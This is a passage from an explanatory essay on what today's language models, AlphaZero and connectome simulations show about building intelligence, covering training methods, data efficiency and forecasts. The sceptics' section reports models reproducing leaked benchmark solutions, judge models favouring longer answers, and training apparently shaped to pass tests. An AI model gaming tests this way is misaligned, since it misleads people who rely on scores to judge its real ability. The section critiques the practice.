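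They posted it two weeks after the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly's brain and released a video of it controlling a digital body, as The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* recounts. Many amateurs have since made the male fly's brain play video games. Mineault checked the projects whose code he could find, and most didn't use the fly's own wiring all the way from the senses to movement. The creator of one demonstration, in which a fly plays the rhythm game Beat Saber, said it had learned a single track and couldn't play others. Mineault says getting the full loop to work in an intact wiring diagram is still a research problem.

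Training made up for the sphinx having the wrong brain. That is a warning for a biologist, but an engineer who only wants a walking machine could take it as good news, because it suggests that a good learning procedure may be more useful to her than an accurate diagram of a brain.

The worm's wiring diagram is forty years old, and simulations based on it still reproduce only parts of its behaviour, such as crawling. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. Correcting a map of it by hand at the same rate per neuron would take some 20 million person-years, although better software should reduce that a great deal. A human map might also be less useful than a fly's. Mineault notes that fly brains are much alike and that their wiring largely determines what they do, whereas much of what a mammal's cortex does depends on learning. A map of one woman's cortex would therefore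 record a lot of what she had learned, such as her first language, without necessarily showing how she learned it.

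## What the AI systems built so far show

The strongest AI systems of 2026 also came more from a good learning procedure than from any map of a brain. They are large language models, neural networks that companies train mainly on text. They are better evidence about the evolutionary argument than octopuses and aeroplanes in one respect, because engineers built them in an attempt to produce general intelligence.

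### Proofs and programs

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes below any number can stray from a standard estimate. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, notes that this is probably more Lean code than people had ever written. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof as correct.

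Alpöge guided Claude for months, but some results need much less help. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt.

Progress in software has been almost as fast. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving, said that AI agents couldn't yet do an employee's job and that getting them there would take about a decade (Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy*). Eight months later, in a post that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, he wrote of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 that working software increasingly came out "on a tap". His examples ranged from single-project apps to giant research projects. This is a user's impression and not a measurement, but he had recently been unimpressed with AI agents.

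### How engineers make a language model

Companies differ in the details, but the usual recipe has three stages.

1. **Prediction.** Engineers start with a network whose billions of adjustable numbers are random. They feed it text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the network has to predict each next token. After "The capital of France is", it might at first give "Paris" a probability of one in a hundred thousand. Gradient descent then adjusts the numbers to make the right token more probable. Engineers call this stage pre-training.
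2. **Examples.** They train the network further on good answers that people have written or chosen, so that it responds to a question and doesn't merely continue the text.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model attempts problems, often ones whose answers a computer can check, and training makes whatever it did in successful attempts more likely.

In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, described a weakness of the last stage (Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*). A model may take thousands of steps before it reaches an answer, and in the simplest method it learns nothing until then, whereas a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. The score for the answer then applies to every step. If a model solves a problem in five of a hundred attempts, training makes all the steps in those five more likely, including any wrong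 turns that happened to do no harm.

### Building without understanding

This recipe contains no theory of how to reason, translate or prove theorems. Karpathy told Patel that researchers had "stumbled" on the transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models. The trained models also have abilities that nobody designed. A suitably trained transformer that is given several pairs of numbers that lie on a straight line, and one number from another pair, can work out the missing number without any change to its adjustable numbers. Researchers have found signs that the network does this by running something like a small gradient descent of its own, but Karpathy said "who knows" when summarizing how such learning works.

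The builders of language models understood the learning procedure well enough to run it but knew very little about how the finished system would think. Kokotajlo's imaginary sceptic, who listed everything people didn't know about birds, would have made the same mistake about language models, because building them didn't require knowing how they would think.

Engineers have built a good deal of intelligence without understanding minds, so a lack of understanding is a weaker reason than it once seemed for expecting AI to be far off. But systems that nobody understands can't show whether minds are easy to build once people understand them.

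The AI systems built so far show that finding the right procedure can be harder than trying it out. According to Sutskever, researchers built the image classifier AlexNet on two graphics chips, and no experiment in the original 2017 transformer paper used more than 64. He estimates that those 64 equal about two of today's chips. Patel objected, and Sutskever agreed, that the transformer didn't become famous straight away and that people built on it because it kept working at larger scales. So a small laboratory could afford to test the idea, but learning how useful it was took years and much bigger machines.

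### Borrowed intelligence

The most serious objection to treating these systems as a test of the evolutionary argument is that they learn from text written by people. That text records a culture produced by minds that had already evolved, so on this view a language model is more like a copy of human intelligence than a second discovery of intelligence.

The Riemann proof illustrates how much a model can draw on existing mathematics. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, said the argument uses most of the number theory of the last fifty years. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search, starting from a simpler mathematical setting, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

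Human mathematicians rely just as heavily on earlier work, and one who had to rediscover fifty years of number theory alone would prove nothing new. But a mathematician has a brain that evolution made good at learning, while a language model starts from random numbers and has to get the ability to use knowledge from the text as well. Karpathy thinks pre-training gives the network both facts and small internal procedures for solving problems. He would like to strip out most of the facts, which he suspects get in the way, and keep what he calls the "cognitive core".

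The objection doesn't weaken the claim that minds can be built, because a machine that learned to reason from human writing can still reason, as a child who learned arithmetic from her parents can still add.

Engineers built these systems using human writing, which is a product of minds that evolution had already made. Evolution had no such help, so the inference from its success to theirs is much weaker. Using evolution's results was sensible because it spared the engineers from repeating its search, but it means their success doesn't show that they could have carried out that search themselves.

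A network's ability to learn from human writing also doesn't rule out that evolution was lucky. Suppose intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion. The inhabitants of that planet would still have libraries, and a network could learn from them just as well as if intelligence were common. Karpathy told Patel he was surprised that intelligence had evolved at all. He would have expected most planets like Earth to have bacteria and perhaps animals "doing animal-like things".

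It might be rare because learning is useful only within a narrow range of conditions, an idea Patel attributed to the writer Gwern. A skill that matters enough in a stable environment can evolve to be present from birth, and one that matters too little isn't worth learning. The ability to learn could evolve only in environments that happened to fall between these extremes, whereas engineers can choose tasks that reward learning.

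### Squirrels, zebras and ghosts

Richard Sutton thinks anyone who understood a squirrel would nearly understand people, and he regards the borrowing as a mistake. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that a language model learns what a person would say rather than what will happen. He said it has no goal in the outside world and gets no feedback in an ordinary conversation on whether it said the right thing. Patel answered that the model does predict something, the next token, and that training corrects it when it is wrong. Sutton replied that the next token is the model's own action, not the world's response to it.

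He also denied that children start by imitating, since infants wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone showing them which muscles to use. In his view, animals learn by prediction and trial and error, never from a list of correct actions.

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods that take advantage of more computation do far better than methods that rely on human knowledge. Language models use enormous amounts of computation, but they also contain a great deal of human knowledge, so he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them.

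Patel gave a fuller answer in a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said that fossil fuels will run out but burning them didn't lead civilisation to a dead end, and that human text may likewise be a good way to get started. He also thinks the systems that eventually replace language models will probably work as Sutton wants. The reinforcement learning stage already supplies some of what Sutton found missing, because a model working on a proof has a goal and can be wrong. Sutton allowed for this, since he considers mathematics a matter of working out consequences but thinks the physical world has to be learned by acting in it.

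Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, questioned whether animals support Sutton's argument. A newborn zebra runs after its mother within a few dozen minutes. It couldn't learn to run that quickly if it began by twitching its muscles at random, as a reinforcement learning program would. Like Zador, Karpathy concluded that most of the ability comes from evolution, and he added that much of what looks like learning in animals is the brain maturing. Engineers can't rerun evolution, but they have a vast supply of documents to train on, so he called pre-training "our crappy evolution". He wrote that the result is less like an animal than a ghost, an imperfect replica made from humanity's writings, and suggested that ghosts may turn out to be to animals what planes are to birds.

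Patel questioned Karpathy's comparison of pre-training to evolution. He argued that a genome is too small to list a brain's connections, so evolution seems to supply a way of learning, whereas pre-training supplies knowledge. Karpathy called this a fair point and answered with his distinction between facts and problem-solving procedures.

The zebra example is weak evidence about thinking, because running is one of the oldest things legged animals do. Karpathy still extends the point to thinking, saying that people hardly use reinforcement learning for intellectual work. Zvi disagrees in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, saying that he predicts people, including himself, better when he assumes they do use it for such work.

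### AlphaZero and its successors

The other case people cite to show that a machine could learn everything from experience is AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2017. Michael Nielsen contrasts it with Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 and that contained a lot of expert chess knowledge. AlphaZero started with only the rules, and learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi in a loop:

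1. A network, random at first, suggests moves and estimates who is winning.
2. A search program uses those suggestions to look some moves ahead, and plays the move that comes out best.
3. When the game ends, training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search chose and the final result.
4. The improved network plays the next games against itself.

AlphaZero surpassed AlphaGo, an earlier program that started by learning from human games of Go. So in at least one kind of difficult thinking, a machine did better without anything from human players.

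AlphaZero needed a lot of practice, though, playing about 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours. Someone who played ten games a day for forty years would play 146,000, about one three-hundredth as many. AlphaZero could play so many because simulating a chess game takes little computation and the rules settle who won. Karpathy calls Go, as a problem for a machine, "a harder version of tic tac toe", and finds it difficult to see what the real-world equivalent would be.

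Mathematics and programming are closer to Go than most work, because a computer can check a proof or run a program. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported on R1-Zero, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning without first showing it human examples of how to reason. Its score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%. Later that year Andrew Zhao and colleagues had a model invent its own programming problems and learn to solve them, with a computer running the code to check the answers.

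Both experiments started from a network already trained on an enormous amount of human text. They show that a model can add to what it learned from that text, but they don't show that it could have succeeded without it.

| Learner | What it starts with | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Random numbers and the rules of a game | Its own games |
| Language model | Random numbers | Human text, then its own attempts at problems |
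| Newborn zebra | A brain shaped by evolution | Very little before it can run |
| Child | A brain shaped by evolution | Its senses, its own attempts and other people |

### Eleven trillion words

Patel mentions that Llama 3, a language model Meta released in 2024, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words at three-quarters of a word per token. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year. A child at the top of that range hears 84 million words by the age of twelve, so Llama 3 was trained on about 130,000 times as many.

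The comparison is partly unfair, because Llama 3 also learned law, medicine and several languages. The best entries in BabyLM's first year were trained on 100 million words or fewer, yet they scored higher on tests of grammar and comprehension than some models trained on trillions. So a network may not need trillions of words to learn how a language works, and it probably uses many of them to learn about the world.

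Children also take in data through their eyes, but this can't explain much of the difference, because children who have been blind from birth also learn to talk and reason. For sighted children, the amount of data is large. It takes 17 bits to pick one token from Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000, so its training text came to about 2.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits. Koch and colleagues estimated that the retina sends 10 million bits a second, and at that rate one eye sends as much data to the brain in about 300 days.

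Evolution is a more promising explanation, and Sutskever proposes a way to test it. If people learn quickly because evolution gave them a head start, they should be quick mainly at things their ancestors did. He grants that this may be true of seeing and moving. A teenager can learn to drive in ten hours, but Sutskever remembers loving cars at five and thinks he could already recognise them well enough to drive. Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them, yet people learn them from much less data than a model needs. He concludes that people have a better general method of learning than models do, not just more built-in knowledge.

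Recent skills may still depend on old ones. Reading, for example, is only a few thousand years old but uses parts of the brain that evolved to recognise shapes. Sutskever's evidence therefore doesn't rule out that evolution contributed a lot to recent skills. If he is right, though, that is encouraging for engineers, because one general method is probably easier to copy than a large store of inherited knowledge.

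Sutskever also suggested that emotions are part of the method. He recalled reading about a man whose brain damage had taken away his feelings. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to decide which socks to wear. Perhaps people use emotions to judge how well they are doing long before the final result. A model lacks that kind of signal halfway through a long problem. Sutskever was recalling a single case and offered it only as a hint.

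Sutskever said that people's ability to learn this way is "a proof that it can be done". This applies the existence proof to efficient learning instead of intelligence as a whole, and it likewise doesn't show that the task is easy. He said he had many opinions about how to do it but that circumstances made them hard to discuss. He also said that neurons might do more computing than people think, which would make the task harder.

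### Remembering and moving

A language model normally stops learning when its training ends. It can use what someone tells it during a conversation, but its adjustable numbers stay the same. Patel calculated that the 70 billion adjustable numbers in one version of Llama 3 hold about 0.07 bits for each token in its training. Each token in the current conversation takes up 320 kilobytes of working memory, which is 35 million times as much. Karpathy compares a model's memory of its training to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago.

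People can save notes and add them to a model's input at the start of the next conversation. Making the model itself retain new material is harder, because training a network on that material tends to degrade what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton calls the problem "totally curable", as Sequoia Capital reports, and has founded the company Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that never stop learning. They aim to build a network with a trillion adjustable numbers that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a brain uses.

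Robots still lagged far behind people in physical skill in late 2025. Sutskever said robots could become dexterous after a huge amount of training in simulation, but that a robot that learned new skills in the real world as fast as a person seemed "very out of reach".

Driving shows how long the last part of such a job can take. Carnegie Mellon University had a truck that drove itself in 1986, and Karpathy remembers a flawless ride in one of Google's self-driving cars in about 2014. Eleven years later he said the work was nowhere near done. He describes it as a "march of nines", in which going from 90% reliability to 99% takes as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%. Patel estimates that human drivers make about one mistake every 400,000 miles. If each mile counts as one trial, a car needs between five and six nines to match that, and Karpathy says his team at Tesla managed two or three in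 five years.

Someone who saw only the 2014 ride would think the problem was almost solved. People could also overestimate machines that do impressive things in other fields, though this matters less where someone can check the work and throw out the failures, as with a proof.

### The sceptics' case

Landgrebe and Smith, who believe that general AI is mathematically impossible, argue that high test scores are poor evidence against their view. One of their main examples is SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real faults in published software. The best systems scored around 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test after auditing 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and finding serious flaws in 59.4% of them. OpenAI also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions, presumably because those solutions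 were in their training data. Leading models scored about 23% on a harder test, built partly from private software, when it first came out.

Landgrebe and Smith cite similar problems elsewhere. When researchers hid wrong options from multiple-choice questions, some commercial models could guess what they were, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the questions before. Models that mark other models' work give longer answers higher marks. They see all this as an example of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it.

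Sutskever, who is not sceptical about AI in general, has a related worry. He thinks models are like a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, but most people would expect a student who does well after 100 hours to have a better career. He described asking a model to fix a bug and watching it introduce a second one. When he complained about the second, the model brought back the first. He said companies choose what models practise in reinforcement learning, and he suspects they take inspiration from the tests they want the models to pass.

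Some of this evidence is less damaging than it looks. Many of the flawed problems rejected correct solutions, so scores on those were too low. More importantly, no model can have memorised the proof of a theorem that nobody had proved. The Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed that the proof establishes the right statement. They also ran it through several independently written checkers, two of which have been proved never to accept a false proof, so the result didn't depend on an examiner who might be impressed by a long answer.

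A sceptic can accept the proof and still defend Landgrebe and Smith's argument, because mathematics has exact rules and their argument concerns open-ended surroundings that keep changing. An expert also spent months guiding the work. But this defence makes a large concession, that a machine can help to solve problems that had defeated the best human minds for over 150 years.

Whether to call such a system generally intelligent depends partly on the definition. Sarma and colleagues describe a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but didn't give the full automation of labour the same chance until 2116. Sutskever says that a person doesn't meet the usual standard either, because everyone lacks a huge amount of knowledge and has to learn on the job. Today's models can solve new problems in many unrelated domains, but they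 are weak at learning, which Hassabis made the centre of his definition.

### Moravec and McCarthy fifty years later

In 1976 Moravec thought electronics could close a millionfold gap in computing power with the brain in a decade, while McCarthy thought even a billionfold increase might not be enough without new ideas.

Moravec was badly wrong about the decade. His own later figures have the computing power available at a given price rising a millionfold between 1940 and 1980, which works out at about 32-fold in ten years. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, did much better. He began with the retina, which detects about a million edges and movements ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed roughly 100 instructions for each detection, so matching a retina would take a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the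 retina, which gave him:

10<sup>9</sup> instructions per second × 100,000 = 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second

He expected a machine that fast to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, performs about 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second and went on sale in January 2025 at $1,999, or about $1,000 in 1998 money. Arithmetic operations and instructions aren't quite the same, but the forecast was very close for one made 27 years ahead.

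Moravec was also right about how programs would change. In the late 1980s, programs that read printed text relied on rules that people had written. When computers became ten times faster, programs that learned from examples replaced these, and Moravec expected the same change everywhere. He also predicted that large central computers would do the training and that makers would copy the results into many smaller machines. Companies now do this, but it is also why their models stop learning when training ends.

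McCarthy's doubt has also held up well. Stanford's computer ran about a million instructions a second, and a billion times that is roughly the speed of one H100 chip. Nobody has got human-level intelligence out of an H100 with the methods of 1976, which were mostly search and handwritten rules. Today's AI systems took new ideas, including the transformer and pre-training.

His other claim, that the computers of 1976 were already fast enough if programmed properly, looks much worse. A computer that slow would need about 16 trillion years to repeat the training of Grok 4. Even with a trained model the size of the larger Llama 3, and far more memory than any computer then had, it would produce about one token every day and a half. McCarthy had allowed the laboratory's computer about as long to process a single picture. A program that needs far less computation may exist, and the brain's efficient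 learning is a reason to look for one, but nobody has found it.

The same disagreement continues in a milder form. Sutskever told Patel in 2025 that the years from 2020 had been an age of scaling, that a further hundredfold increase would help but not transform everything, and that the field needed new ideas again. Within a year, models had helped settle several of the most famous problems in mathematics. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of that came from bigger training runs and how much from better ideas, because the companies publish little about either.
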